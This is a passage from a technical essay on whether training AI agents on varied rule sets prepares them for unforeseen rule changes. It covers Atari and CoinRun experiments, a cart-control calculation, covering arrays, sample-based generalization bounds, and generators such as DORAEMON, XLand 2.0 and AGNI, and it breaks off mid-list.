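The failures suggest how it happened. Of the 1,194 test cases with runtime errors, the version trained on clean examples failed 808. In 380 of those, it made no second call, often telling the user to try again later. The version trained on varied examples failed 702 and made no second call in about 240 of them, but it made more wrong calls, about 462 compared with 428. Zhou and colleagues conclude that varied training made the model more persistent. Persistence helps here because every error is temporary and a second attempt with the correct tool earns full credit, but it would not help if the tool had been permanently withdrawn.

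In a further test, Zhou and colleagues ran all three arms of the ideal comparison. The held-out axis was misleading information about cost and speed. Accuracy on such cases was 18.8% after clean training, 23.0% after training on reworded text and decoy tools, and 30.3% when a training set of the same size also included misleading information. This gives

$$T=\frac{23.0-18.8}{30.3-18.8}\approx 0.37.$$

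Variation on the other axes bought a little over a third of the improvement, and the rest required practice with the change itself.

I would not lean hard on the exact number.

The held-out cases include decoy tools with tempting names, and decoy tools also appeared in training, so the axes are closely related. The misleading information is only text that the model reads and does not affect the scoring. The comparison also covers only one small model. It does show that $T$ can be above zero and well below 1 in the same experiment.

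All versions were pretrained on the same text, which probably included many error messages, so pretraining cannot explain the differences between them. The training method also mattered. A version trained to imitate clean examples, without reinforcement learning, had a gap of 57.7 points after runtime errors.

### Agents that practised on a single game

People often cite experiments on Atari video games as evidence that learned policies cannot cope with changed rules. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues altered the memory of running games to produce more than 200 variations, most of them easier than the original. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Frostbite, they lined up the floating ice blocks and held them still.

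Agents that played the original games well did much worse on most variations. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard algorithms, lost more than half its performance on 10 of 15 games, although its average over a wider set of variations stayed above expert human level. People who had practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes improved on 13 of the same 15 games. They did slightly worse on one and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, where the maze had changed.

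A rule change can remove a cue that an agent relies on. In Pong, the computer opponent moves its paddle up and down with the ball, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the opponent's paddle and return the ball without really tracking it. Blüml and colleagues made the opponent stand still whenever the ball travelled towards the agent, which removed this cue without changing how the ball behaved.

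These agents trained only on the original games, like $S_{\text{one}}$ in the three-agent test. Their failures show how badly training on one rule set can prepare an agent, but they do not show that training on variants fails. If the opponent had behaved differently from episode to episode, its paddle's position would have predicted the ball's position poorly, and training would have favoured agents that watched the ball. Such agents might also have coped with other changes to the opponent. Blüml and colleagues call domain randomization a partial defence against such shortcuts, but they do not test it.

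A trained agent can fail even when no rule has changed. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using Amidar, a game in which the player collects points by tracing the lines of a grid. They filled in one line segment before play began, which brought the agent closer to finishing the level, but its reward fell to about a tenth. This agent too had trained on a single version of the game, so its failure doesn't show whether training on varied versions would have helped.

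### Variation without a list of rules

Some training methods produce variety without anyone specifying what might change. In *Network Randomization*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2019) passed an agent's view of the game through an extra network layer whose weights they redrew at random at every training iteration. The layer scrambled colours and textures but left the layout recognisable. The agent saw the original picture about a tenth of the time.

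An ordinary agent trained on one level of CoinRun, a platform game, succeeded in 100% of attempts on the original background and in 34.6% when only the background changed. Another agent was trained with a random layer that scrambled the pictures and a term that encouraged similar internal responses to the clean and scrambled versions. It succeeded in 78.1% of attempts on new backgrounds. An agent trained with the more conventional method of randomly adjusting brightness, contrast and saturation succeeded in 43.1%.

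Nobody had to list the backgrounds in advance, so this counts against a narrow reading of premise 1. But the random layer is itself a generator, and it varies appearance. CoinRun's rules stayed the same throughout, and the best action in a given situation did not depend on the background. Recolouring the picture cannot teach an agent what to do when a jump covers twice the distance.

Wellmer and Kwok (2021), in *Dropout's Dream Land*, varied the dynamics in a similar way. They trained a neural network to predict how a game would respond to each action, then trained an agent entirely inside those predictions. An agent trained this way tends to exploit the network's mistakes. To prevent that, they randomly switched off some of the network's units at every step, a technique called dropout, so that the agent faced a slightly different simulator each time. When the agents played the real games,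 dropout raised the average score from 388 to 610 in car racing and from 849 to 933 in a game of dodging fireballs. The second gain is modest given how much scores varied between episodes.

Nobody had listed the differences between the predicted game and the real one, but the agent coped with them better after training with random variation. However, these differences were errors in a simulator that already resembled the game, and the game's rules never changed. The form of the variation also mattered, since adding a little random noise to the simulated state at each step raised the car-racing score only to 442.

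Two details of this work suggest that the kind of variation matters. When Wellmer and Kwok switched off units in a network that had not learned to work with missing units, the car-racing score in a slightly simplified version of the game fell to −43, about as bad as random play. They explain that this randomization changed the task itself. They also never switched off the input that carries the agent's action, because in some games a blank action would mean a specific action, such as moving left. They thus varied almost everything about the simulated response except which action the agent had taken.

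Kumar and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in a simulation that had uneven ground but no sinking ground, obstructive plants or stairs. In their trials, the real robot walked on sand and mud and through tall grass without a failure, and managed the steps of a hiking trail in 70% of attempts.

In 2019, OpenAI trained a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube, using simulations that varied more widely as the agent improved. The real hand kept turning the cube while wearing a rubber glove, with two fingers tied together, and while someone prodded it with a toy giraffe, although OpenAI had not trained it for any of these conditions. These demonstrations show that such transfer can happen, but without a controlled comparison they do not show how much was due to varied training rather than a capable policy or a task that tolerates errors.

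Another approach applies forces without modelling their causes. Packer and colleagues describe earlier work in which an adversary tried to destabilise simulated walkers as they trained. The adversary's shoves can stand in for gusts, collisions or soft ground, so the designer does not have to imagine each one separately.

### Pushes and reversed controls

A simple calculation suggests why a robot might cope with mud that it never practised on and yet fail if someone swapped two of its cables. Suppose an agent has to keep a cart at the centre of a track. At step $t$, the cart is at distance $x_t$ from the centre, with positive values to the right. A command $u_t$ moves it by $b\,u_t$, where $b$ is the strength of the motor. Anything the designer left out, such as wind or a nudge, moves it by a further $d_t$:

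$$x_{t+1}=x_t+b\,u_t+d_t$$

Suppose also that training has produced the policy $u_t=-\tfrac12 x_t$, which pushes the cart back towards the centre in proportion to its distance. With $b=1$, the cart covers half the remaining distance at each step, so $x_{t+1}=\tfrac12x_t+d_t$. If no outside push exceeds 0.1, the cart settles within

$$\frac{0.1}{1-\tfrac12}=0.2$$

of the centre. This holds for steady pushes, alternating pushes and pushes in any other pattern. The policy needs no information about their cause.

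It also tolerates a change in the motor. At half strength, each step removes only a quarter of the distance, and the limit becomes $0.1/(1-\tfrac34)=0.4$. Without outside pushes, the cart returns to the centre for any motor strength between 0 and 4. But if someone reverses the motor, then $b=-1$ and

$$x_{t+1}=\tfrac32x_t+d_t.$$

Each correction now increases the error by 50%. Even with no outside push, a cart that starts 0.2 from the centre is more than 11 away after ten steps.

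Training on variants has its effect before the rule changes, by determining which policy the agent learns. If the cart always started in the same place with the same motor, the agent could earn full reward by repeating a memorised list of commands, without observing the cart's position. That policy would fail at the first gust of wind. Varying the motor's strength makes a memorised list unreliable and favours a policy that reacts to the cart's position. Such a policy also handles wind, so in this example variation on one axis protects the agent on another, and $T$ is above zero for wind. The same training gives no protection against the reversed motor.

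Closely similar changes could occur in the grid world. If the floor became slippery and sometimes moved the agent one square sideways, an agent that checked its position at every step could walk back. If the commands for turning left and right were swapped, each attempted correction would turn the agent further from its route. The waiting door differs from both cases because the agent sees no error to correct. It stands in front of a closed door that contains enough keys, and training never rewarded one action over another in that situation.

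Packer and colleagues saw signs of this general steadiness in their walking robots. Agents trained on varied versions of HalfCheetah leaned forward, and in harsher settings they took shorter, stiffer steps. They could recover from falling on their faces and from violent leaps. Packer and colleagues suggest that the gait arose to counteract difficult settings. A short, stiff stride would probably also help on a slope or a loose surface, but the researchers tested neither.

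The calculation is exact for the cart, but extending it to neural networks and walking robots is an inference. That inference fits the results for robots on soft ground and for the runtime errors, which interrupt the model once and then disappear, so trying again is the right correction. None of these studies trained agents on variants and then reversed or exchanged their commands, so the prediction that varied training will not help in those cases rests on the calculation.

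A bounded push can still be too strong for an agent to correct, as the sideways force was in Boult and colleagues' CartPole experiment. If a cart's motor can move it by at most 1 per step, no policy can hold it in place against a steady push of 2. The agent also has to perceive the error correctly. In CoinRun, the new backgrounds didn't change the effect of any action, but the ordinary agent's success still fell by almost two thirds. A change that looks trivial to a person may alter the measurements the agent relies on to make corrections.

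An agent with memory might cope with the reversed motor by noticing that its corrections make matters worse and trying the opposite command. The fixed policy in the calculation cannot discover a new rule during use in this way. To find out whether varied training produces this ability, an experimenter could test the three agents from the start of this section with an unfamiliar push and, separately, with reversed commands, and compare $T$ in the first episode and after several more.

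## How fast rule sets multiply and how many must be sampled

According to premise 2, training would fall short even if a designer had thought of every axis that matters, because the axes combine into too many rule sets. With $v$ values on each of $k$ axes, the generator can produce $v^k$ rule sets. Twenty axes with two values each give $2^{20}=1{,}048{,}576$. If the generator draws them all with equal probability, an agent that trains for a million episodes will miss about 39% of them. Forty such axes give about 1.1 trillion rule sets. The same agent would then encounter fewer than one in a million of them, and a simulator running a thousand episodes per second would need 35 years to run each one once.

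The number of combinations can be large even when each axis has only a few values. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) built instructions for a robot arm from five parts (verb, size, colour, object and position). Each part had five or six options, which gave 6,480 different instructions.

The numbers grow faster still if rules can be stacked. Suppose a designer writes a library of 100 production rules like those in XLand 2.0, and each world uses five of them. That allows 75,287,520 selections. The order of the rules can matter too. If a sphere touches a cube and a pyramid at the same moment, the rule that the program applies first uses up the sphere, and the other rule has nothing left to act on. Counting each order separately gives 9,034,502,400 worlds. (DeepMind's adaptive agent trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks from XLand 2.0, less than one part in $10^{29}$ of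 the more than $10^{40}$ possible.)

But one policy can work in many rule sets. In the grid world, the policy that experiments at the door works in all 24. With 20 key colours instead of four, there would be 120 rule sets, and the same policy would still work, only more slowly. The number of rule sets matters if an agent has to practise combinations one by one, but much less if it can learn the axes separately and combine them.

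### Eight configurations for twenty axes

Software testers face the same explosion when a program has many settings. Their way round it relies on the observation that a fault often needs only a few settings to coincide, whatever the others are. The tests then don't have to include every configuration, only every combination of a few settings. A covering array is a list of configurations with that property. Here is one for a simplified grid world with three two-valued axes:

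| Configuration | Key that opens the door | Lava | Keys needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellow | deadly | 1 |
| 2 | blue | harmless | 1 |
| 3 | blue | deadly | 2 |
| 4 | yellow | harmless | 2 |

In any two columns, all four combinations of values appear, so four of the eight possible rule sets contain every pair.

For pairs of two-valued axes, mathematicians know exactly how far $N$ configurations can stretch. Sarkar, Colbourn and colleagues (2016), in *Partial Covering Arrays*, credit Katona and, independently, Kleitman and Spencer with the result that the largest possible number of axes is

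$$\binom{N-1}{\lceil N/2\rceil}.$$

*Structures and lower bounds for binary covering arrays* (2011) dates both proofs to 1973. Seven configurations can handle at most $\binom{6}{4}=15$ axes and eight can handle up to $\binom{7}{4}=35$, so 20 axes need eight configurations.

Eight configurations are enough to cover all four combinations of values for any two axes. The two values on each axis can be called "off" and "on". Every axis is off in the first configuration and on in exactly four of the other seven, with a different set of four for each axis. There are 35 such sets, so this works for up to 35 axes. For any two axes, the first configuration gives off–off. Two sets of four drawn from seven must overlap, which gives on–on. Because the two sets differ but have the same size, each contains a configuration that the other lacks, which gives on–off and off–on.

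Larger combinations need more configurations, but the number needed grows slowly as axes are added. The last column below uses an upper bound that Sarkar and colleagues prove.

| Two-valued axes | Possible rule sets | Configurations needed for every pair | Configurations sufficient for every combination of six values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 6 | 604 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 8 | 935 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 9 | 1,227 |

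Going from 20 axes to 40 multiplies the rule sets by a million and adds fewer than 300 configurations to the last column.

Whether this helps depends on how many factors real faults involve. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) studied this question from 1999 to 2004. According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most failures, three or more caused progressively fewer, and all or nearly all failures involved at most six. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009) report that pairwise testing could identify 50% to 97% of software faults, depending on the study.

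Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) knew of only three earlier studies that measured fault interactions. One covered a single screen of a database with two known faults, and another reviewed 15 years of medical device recalls. A summary of six studies, *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, puts the maximum at four to six interacting factors but calls the data "certainly not conclusive". NIST's *Our Research Program* later refers to thousands of failure reports with no more than six interacting factors.

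These faults occurred in conventional software, where a fault may come from a line of code that checks two or three conditions, such as whether altitude is zero and volume is below 2.2. A neural network has no such lines, and the NIST data don't show that its failures depend on equally few factors.

A more serious difficulty is that testing on eight configurations differs from learning from eight. A tester checks a program that already exists, and passing is informative because nobody wrote the program to fit those eight cases. An agent in training adjusts to its cases and can earn full reward by memorising them. In the small table above, any two values determine the third. An agent that has found that the yellow key is right and lava is deadly can conclude that the door needs one key, which is always correct during training. In the four rule sets that the table leaves out, the same reasoning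 always gives the wrong number of keys, and an agent that stops after one key fails whenever the door needs two.

### Robots and unpractised combinations

*Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders, 2026) found memorisation of this sort in a simulated robot arm. SmolVLA, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements, learned from demonstrations to grasp one of five objects on a table. Each object appeared in three of five regions during training, so the demonstrations covered every object and every region but only 15 of the 25 pairings.

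The network grasped the right object in 44% of attempts on pairings from training, but never on the other ten pairings. The gripper ended within 5 cm of the right object in every attempt on familiar pairings, but in only 2% of attempts on new ones. It still grasped some object in 31% of attempts on new pairings, so the skill of grasping had partly survived. The network had apparently learned where each object usually lay instead of what it looked like.

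Other robots have combined what they learned much better. In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) taught a real robot arm to put a fork into a container in an office kitchen. They varied five factors, with four values each: the type of fork, its position, the type of container, the height of the table and the texture of its surface. Covering every combination would have required 1,024 set-ups. They used 16, a base set-up and the 15 that differed from it in only one factor, with ten demonstrations of each.

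They then changed two factors at once, using values that the arm had trained on separately. It succeeded in 59 of 90 cases, compared with 22 for an arm trained on the same number of demonstrations, all in the base set-up. Both had also learned from a large collection of earlier robot demonstrations. Without that collection, the arm with varied practice succeeded in only 28 cases. Practice on separate factors therefore carried over to pairs, but mostly when the network had also learned from the earlier demonstrations.

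The result also depended on which factors changed. Combining new forks with new surfaces worked in 8 of 9 cases, while combining new fork positions with new table heights worked in 2 of 9. Gao and colleagues suggest that position and height combine badly because both alter the movement needed to grasp the fork. If they are right, rule changes may be among the harder changes to combine, since they tend to alter what the agent must do.

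Changing one factor at a time from a fixed base also became less effective as factors accumulated. In a simulation with two factors, it generally did better than drawing combinations at random, but with five factors and 100,000 possible combinations, it no longer had a substantial advantage. A design that Gao and colleagues call "stair" did have a substantial advantage over random drawing with five factors. Stair also changes one factor at a time, but it keeps each change when making the next, so the robot sees more varied combinations for the same effort. On the real arm, stair gave 31 successes out of 40 in two unfamiliar kitchens, compared with 24 for single changes from the base.

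Qi and colleagues later compared three ways of choosing demonstrations for a real robot arm. Each of three tasks had two factors with four values each, such as the colour and location of a bun, giving 16 instructions per task. Every method had the same number of changes between set-ups, and the same number of demonstrations within each comparison. Changing one factor at a time from a fixed base did worst, with success rates between 22.9% and 37.5%. Random selection reached 37.5% to 50.0%. The researchers' own design, which combines a diagonal pattern with extra practice on the factor that networks tend to neglect, reached 54.2% to 66.7%. These scores cover all 16 instructions, including the practised ones, so they do not measure performance on new combinations alone. With only 100 demonstrations on the bun task, practising all 16 instructions did much worse than the researchers' design because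 it left too few demonstrations of each instruction.

They attribute the neglect to networks using whichever part of the instruction is easiest to see, which resembles what the memorising agent did in the grid world. They trained networks on data where each colour always went with one object, then asked for an object that was not there, such as a blue cup when the robot arm had only a blue star and a red cup in front of it. One widely used network, π0.5, followed the colour in about 79% of the cases where it chose one of the two. Spreading practice evenly across factors does not correct such a preference, and *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (2025) reports that an even split is rarely efficient for robots.

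All these robots learned by copying demonstrations, not from rewards. The objects, surfaces and instructions changed, but each motor command kept the same effect. These experiments show that networks can combine separate lessons without practising every combination, though they often fail to. The results do not include a success rate for unseen combinations of rules.

### A guarantee that ignores the number of rule sets

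The designer can also handle the huge number of possible rule sets by drawing a large sample at random rather than choosing them carefully. The designer can then use statistics to estimate how far an agent's average return on this sample could be from its average over all the rule sets the generator can produce.

Take one fixed policy whose return always lies between 0 and 1, and let it play one episode in each of $M$ independently drawn rule sets. A standard inequality says that the sample average misses the true average by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $2e^{-2M\varepsilon^2}$. Training complicates this, because the learning algorithm picks its policy after seeing the sample and may pick one that was merely lucky. To allow for that, suppose the algorithm chooses from a finite set $\Pi$ of policies. The chance that any of them misses by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most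 $2|\Pi|e^{-2M\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the bound that Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, state as a lemma. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap for every policy in the set is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\Pi|+\ln(2/\delta)}{2M}}.$$

With $\ln|\Pi|=1000$, $\delta=0.05$ and $M$ equal to one million, this is

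$$\sqrt{\frac{1000+3.7}{2{,}000{,}000}}\approx 0.022.$$

The formula does not include the number of possible rule sets, so the gap is 0.022 whether the generator can produce a million of them or $10^{40}$. For the same reason, a poll of a thousand voters is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. Muratore and colleagues' warning about exponentially growing work would apply to a program that tried every point on a grid of values, but not to the error of a random sample when returns are bounded.

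The formula gives a weak bound when $\ln|\Pi|$ is large. A value of 1000 corresponds to policies that take about 180 bytes to describe. A small network with a million 16-bit weights has $\ln|\Pi|$ of about 11 million, and the formula then gives a gap of 2.35, which is useless because returns cannot differ by more than 1. Bringing the gap back to 0.022 would take about 11 billion sampled rule sets. Wang and colleagues concede that the set of policies is infinite in most applications, and they derive other bounds for environments and policies that respond smoothly to small changes. That assumption does not fit well when a rule determines whether a door opens or stays shut.

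Large models can still satisfy such a bound if the changes made by training take few bits to describe. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) achieved this for language models with billions of parameters that learned from automatically checked answers. They trained a model in the usual way, then taught a second model to imitate it using very few adjustable numbers. The resulting changes were on average 14,796 times more compressible and kept 84% to 97% of the performance. The guaranteed accuracy was within 6% to 11% of the measured accuracy. Their samples were problems in mathematics, programming and similar subjects, but the same reasoning applies to sets of rules.

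A small gap also leaves room for serious failures, because it concerns an average. A policy with a perfect training average could, as far as the formula shows, fail completely on 2.2% of the probability. With 20 two-valued axes and equal probabilities, that is more than 23,000 rule sets. They could include every rule set in which six particular axes take six particular values, since these make up only 1/64, or about 1.6%, of the total. (A policy that never failed once in the million episodes satisfies a stricter bound of about 0.1%, which still allows roughly 1,000 rule sets. Few trained agents have such a record.)

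Those failures matter more if the rule sets where they occur are more common in use than in training. If no rule set is more than ten times as likely in use as it was in training, the expected loss can grow at most tenfold, from 0.022 to 0.22. If one is a hundred times as likely, the bound is uninformative. For a rule set outside the training distribution's support, the ratio of its probability in use to its probability in training is infinite, and the bound would be the same for a policy that always copes with the new rule and one that never does. Wang and colleagues separate "intrinsic" error, which comes from limited sampling, from "external" error, which comes from a changed environment. More samples reduce only the intrinsic error. Zhu and colleagues do not cover environments that shift between training and deployment.

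The formula can also give a guarantee for a different set of problems, but only with examples from that set, so guarding against a rule change this way requires sampling the change beforehand. Because the policy is already fixed when it is tested on these examples, the term $\ln|\Pi|$ disappears, and 1,000 fresh rule sets bring the gap down to about 0.043. With eight randomly drawn rule sets, the gap is 0.48 for testing a fixed policy and 7.9 for learning one by choosing among policies with $\ln|\Pi|=1000$.

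### More environments, or more data from the same ones

$M$ counts independently drawn rule sets, so playing another million episodes under the same rules does not increase it. Readers can easily miss this distinction in recent work on "environment scaling". *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) identifies three uses of the term: collecting more experience in a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under fixed rules, and building new worlds with different rules.

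In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested how the variety of training environments affects language models. They wrote 400 small environments by hand. Each is a program that generates unlimited problems of one kind, such as sorting a list or solving a Sudoku, and checks the answers. They trained four models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of these environments and tested them on 50 others. All four models did better on the unseen environments with each increase in the number of training environments. The improvement did not come from having more data, because even one environment could supply unlimited problems.

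*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 20,000 programming problems from one environment with training on the same number drawn from four. Using four environments gave better results on mathematics problems, which none of the environments contained.

Each added environment seems to help less as the total grows. In *Agent-World* (2026), which trained models to use software tools, average scores on four tests rose from 18.4% with no training environments to 38.5% with 1,978. Most of the improvement came before 500. *EnvFactory* (2026) reports diminishing returns between 50 and 85 environments, but its last step added only ten, so a smaller gain there would be expected anyway.

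Including a rule set in training also does not guarantee that a model learns from it. Zeng and colleagues' method makes problems harder as the model improves. When they instead drew difficulty levels evenly from a fixed range that covered every level the adaptive method had reached, the models consistently did worse. Many of the problems were too easy or too hard to teach the models anything.

*RLVE* chose its 50 test environments at random from the same 400 that supplied its training environments. The same people wrote both sets following the same principles, so the test environments are more like new draws from a generator than unforeseen rule changes. By the sampling argument, performance on such draws should approach training performance as $M$ grows, but 256 environments are too few for the formula to guarantee anything for models of this size.

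The number of rule sets therefore supports only a small part of the case against training on rule variants. An agent will never practise most of the rule sets that a rich generator can produce, so training cannot prepare it by covering them all. But an agent that does well on a large enough random sample will, on average, do nearly as well on the rest of what that generator can draw, however many rule sets there are. It may still fail on particular combinations. If the designer of the 20-axis generator overlooks a twenty-first axis with two values, however, the generator omits 1,048,576 rule sets, and no amount of further sampling will produce any of them.

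## Who decides which rules can vary

If a generator varies twenty axes but omits a twenty-first, the omission is the designer's oversight. According to premise 3, such oversights are unavoidable because someone must choose the axes before training begins. But generators differ widely in how much the designer must specify. Some need a range for every parameter, while others need little more than instructions to a language model.

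### Ranges set by hand

Ordinary domain randomization leaves the most to the designer, who sets every range by hand. *Active Domain Randomization* (Mehta, Diaz and colleagues, 2019) points out that people adjust these ranges by trial and error if the trained policy fails on the real robot. The failure gives them little idea of what to change. This kind of randomization also doesn't change the reward function, so the criterion for success stays the same even when, for example, a puck's mass varies between episodes.

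A list of ranges can miss axes that are not at all exotic. The motion of a robot arm obeys

$$M(q)\,\ddot q+C(q,\dot q)\,\dot q+G(q)=\tau+f,$$

where $q$ is the list of joint positions, $\dot q$ and $\ddot q$ are the joints' velocities and accelerations, $\tau$ is the list of motor torques and $f$ covers friction and disturbances. $M$ describes the arm's inertia, $G$ the pull of gravity and $C$ the forces that arise because the arm is already moving. Xing, Li and colleagues (2021), in *General Robot Dynamics Learning and Gen2Real*, distinguish three ways in which this equation can change. A heavier link changes the numbers in $M$, $C$ and $G$. A joint that turns in a different direction changes the formulas behind those numbers. An extra link changes the size of the matrices. Varying masses and friction around one robot's default values, as Peng and colleagues did, changes only the numbers.

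Xing and colleagues let their generator vary the direction of each joint and the number of links. With six permitted directions per joint, an arm with six links has $6^6=46{,}656$ possible layouts. They trained a motion-prediction network on these arms rather than a policy, but the lesson about generators is the same. Earlier work had fixed both features, and they became variable once somebody thought to vary them. The new generator still built only arms whose links form a single chain, and the researchers concentrated on joints that rotate rather than slide.

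### Algorithms that adjust the ranges

An algorithm can do part of this work. OpenAI's automatic domain randomization, which was used to train a robot hand to turn a Rubik's cube, begins with almost no variation. *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (Tiboni, Klink and colleagues, 2023) explains that the algorithm repeatedly tests the policy at the edge of a parameter's range and widens the range if the average return there is high enough. The designer no longer has to guess how far friction should vary, but still has to include it among the parameters that can vary.

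Mehta and colleagues' method keeps the designer's ranges and learns where to sample within them. One program proposes parameter values. A second program predicts from the agent's behaviour whether it is in a proposed environment or the default one. The first program earns a reward when the prediction is correct, since this means that the new values have changed how the agent acts. Training then concentrates on environments that the agent does not yet handle as it handles the default.

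Mehta and colleagues tried this on a simulated spacecraft that has to land softly, with an engine strength between 8 and 20. For the first 650,000 training steps, the method sampled strengths about equally. It then sampled mostly strong engines until the agent could land with them, and afterwards mostly weak engines, which make landing harder. An agent trained on evenly drawn strengths failed with weak engines, even though its training range included them. Better sampling can therefore fix a weakness within the training range. They also tested some agents outside the training ranges, but only on parameters that had varied in training.

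DORAEMON, the method that Tiboni and colleagues introduced, spreads the training distribution as widely as the agent's performance allows. If $\nu_\phi$ is the distribution over environments, with adjustable settings $\phi$, and $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, the aim is

$$\max_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathcal H(\nu_\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal G(\theta,\phi)\ge\alpha.$$

$\mathcal H$ is entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. $\mathcal G$ is the policy's success rate on environments drawn from $\nu_\phi$, and $\alpha$ is the lowest rate that the designer will accept. The algorithm repeats four steps:

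1. Draw $K$ environments from the current distribution and play an episode in each.
2. Use those episodes to improve the policy with any reinforcement learning algorithm.
3. Use the same episodes to estimate how often the policy would succeed under other, similar distributions.
4. Move to the most spread-out of these distributions whose estimated success rate is at least $\alpha$. If the rate has already fallen below $\alpha$ under the current distribution, first move back towards environments where the policy does better.

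The third step needs no extra episodes because it gives each success a new weight:

$$\hat{\mathcal G}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\nu_{\text{new}}(\xi_k)}{\nu_{\text{old}}(\xi_k)}\,\sigma_k$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is 1 if episode $k$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. A success counts double if its environment would be twice as common under the new distribution. Tiboni and colleagues used continuous parameters but say that the method also allows discrete ones, so it could choose how many keys the door needs in the grid world. Suppose 100 episodes went as follows:

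| Keys needed | Current probability | Episodes | Successes | Proposed probability | Weight of each success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 80 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 15 | 9 | 0.30 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 4 |

The estimated success rate under the proposal is

$$\frac{80\times0.625+9\times2+1\times4}{100}=0.72.$$

With $\alpha=0.7$, the algorithm can accept this proposal if the change is within its step-size limit. Equal probabilities for all three values would give an estimate of 0.60, so the algorithm can't adopt them until the agent improves. These figures rely on only one success with three keys. Such estimates can be too optimistic, so the algorithm needs a way to reverse its changes. But no set of probabilities for one, two and three keys will ever produce a door that needs four keys, or one that opens after a wait.

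Gradually widening the ranges made a large difference on a real robot arm. The arm's policies were trained in simulations that varied 17 parameters, then had to push a real box whose weight was off-centre. Policies trained with DORAEMON succeeded in 60% of 30 attempts, compared with 27% for OpenAI's method. Policies trained on the full ranges from the start never succeeded, and they had learned nothing useful in simulation either. Every simulation used the same kinds of observation, actions and reward. People had named all 17 parameters and decided what would count as a successful push.

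### Searching for levels

Other methods search over whole levels, such as the walls of a maze or the bends of a racetrack. A search for the levels where the agent earns least would soon settle on impossible ones, like a locked door with too few keys. Many methods therefore look for high regret:

$$\text{regret}(\pi,\ell)=\max_{\pi'}J(\pi',\ell)-J(\pi,\ell)$$

$J(\pi,\ell)$ is the average return of policy $\pi$ in level $\ell$. An impossible level again has zero regret. A level where the agent dies in lava it could have walked around has a regret of 1 in the grid world. The best achievable return is usually unknown, so these methods have to estimate regret.

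*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) describes one such method for two-player games, called MAESTRO. It keeps a population of opponents and, for each opponent, a store of levels where the agent's estimated regret is high. The agent then trains on the pairs of opponent and level with the highest estimated regret. As training went on, the chosen levels had more walls in a laser tag game and more sharp turns in a car-racing game. Nobody planned this sequence in advance, but someone had decided that levels would differ in their walls or bends, so the method could not produce a level where the steering was reversed.

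Levels can also vary in terrain and creatures. MiniHack, which Samvelyan presents in the same thesis, is a toolkit for building levels of the dungeon game NetHack from short written descriptions. One description specifies two rivers of lava, water or ice, two random monsters, and trees in place of 5% of the floor. Changing a river from lava to ice changes what happens to an agent that crosses it, which resembles the lava axis in the grid world. The difference is that NetHack already contains the rules for lava and ice, and a description of this kind can select a material but cannot give lava a new effect.

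### A language for rules

XLand 2.0 lets the generator write some of the rules themselves, as production rules that swap one set of objects for another when a condition holds. The list of new objects can be empty, according to *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, so a rule can also simply remove things. Suppose yellow keys and coloured doors were objects in such a language. Two rules would then make a grey door that needs two yellow keys:

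```
near(yellow key, grey door)   ->  brown door
near(yellow key, brown door)  ->  nothing
```

The first key turns the grey door brown, and the second removes it. This language has no parameter for the number of keys, but combining two rules has the same effect. A longer chain of rules might also imitate the waiting door. A key and door could turn into a pair of objects, that pair into another, and so on until the last pair vanished and cleared the passage. This would work if the simulator applied one rule per step and new objects appeared close together. The designers of the rule format need not have thought about keys or waiting. This weakens premise 3, because they chose the parts but not each rule the parts can form.

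The definition also excludes some kinds of change. Every XLand game shares the same controls and physics, and production rules only add to them, so no rule can swap the left and right commands or double the distance of a forward move. A rule always takes effect when its condition holds, so it cannot work only half the time. The reward depends entirely on whether the player's goal is satisfied, so a game cannot penalize the player for each object touched. A designer could extend the language to include any of these changes, but would first have to notice that it was missing.

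What the player knows about the rules can vary too. The game can reveal the rules, hide a whole rule, hide one object wherever it appears in the rules, or name the objects in a condition without stating how they must be related. So two games with the same rules can require quite different amounts of experimenting.

DeepMind combined this language with a method that keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret. The agent sometimes trains on a task from the archive. Otherwise, the method draws a new task and tests the agent on it. If the new task has higher estimated regret than the lowest-regret task in the archive, it replaces that task. An algorithm thus decides which rule sets the agent practices more, but it can choose only from a pool that DeepMind drew beforehand, using a rule format DeepMind wrote.

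### Changes written by a language model

A language model can write a change as code, without a list of parameters or a special rule format. Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) use this ability in *When Successful Strategies Fail* to alter the surroundings of terminal agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by typing commands. Their system, AGNI (Assumption-Guided Novelty Injection), starts from the assumptions a successful agent made. For example, an agent may have saved its work in a certain folder without being told that the folder would accept new files. AGNI can make that folder read-only and leave the task otherwise unchanged.

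OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performs every role in the system. It first attempts a task eight times, and AGNI keeps the task if at least one attempt succeeds. GPT-5.5 then reads the attempts and lists the assumptions behind them. These fall into four groups:

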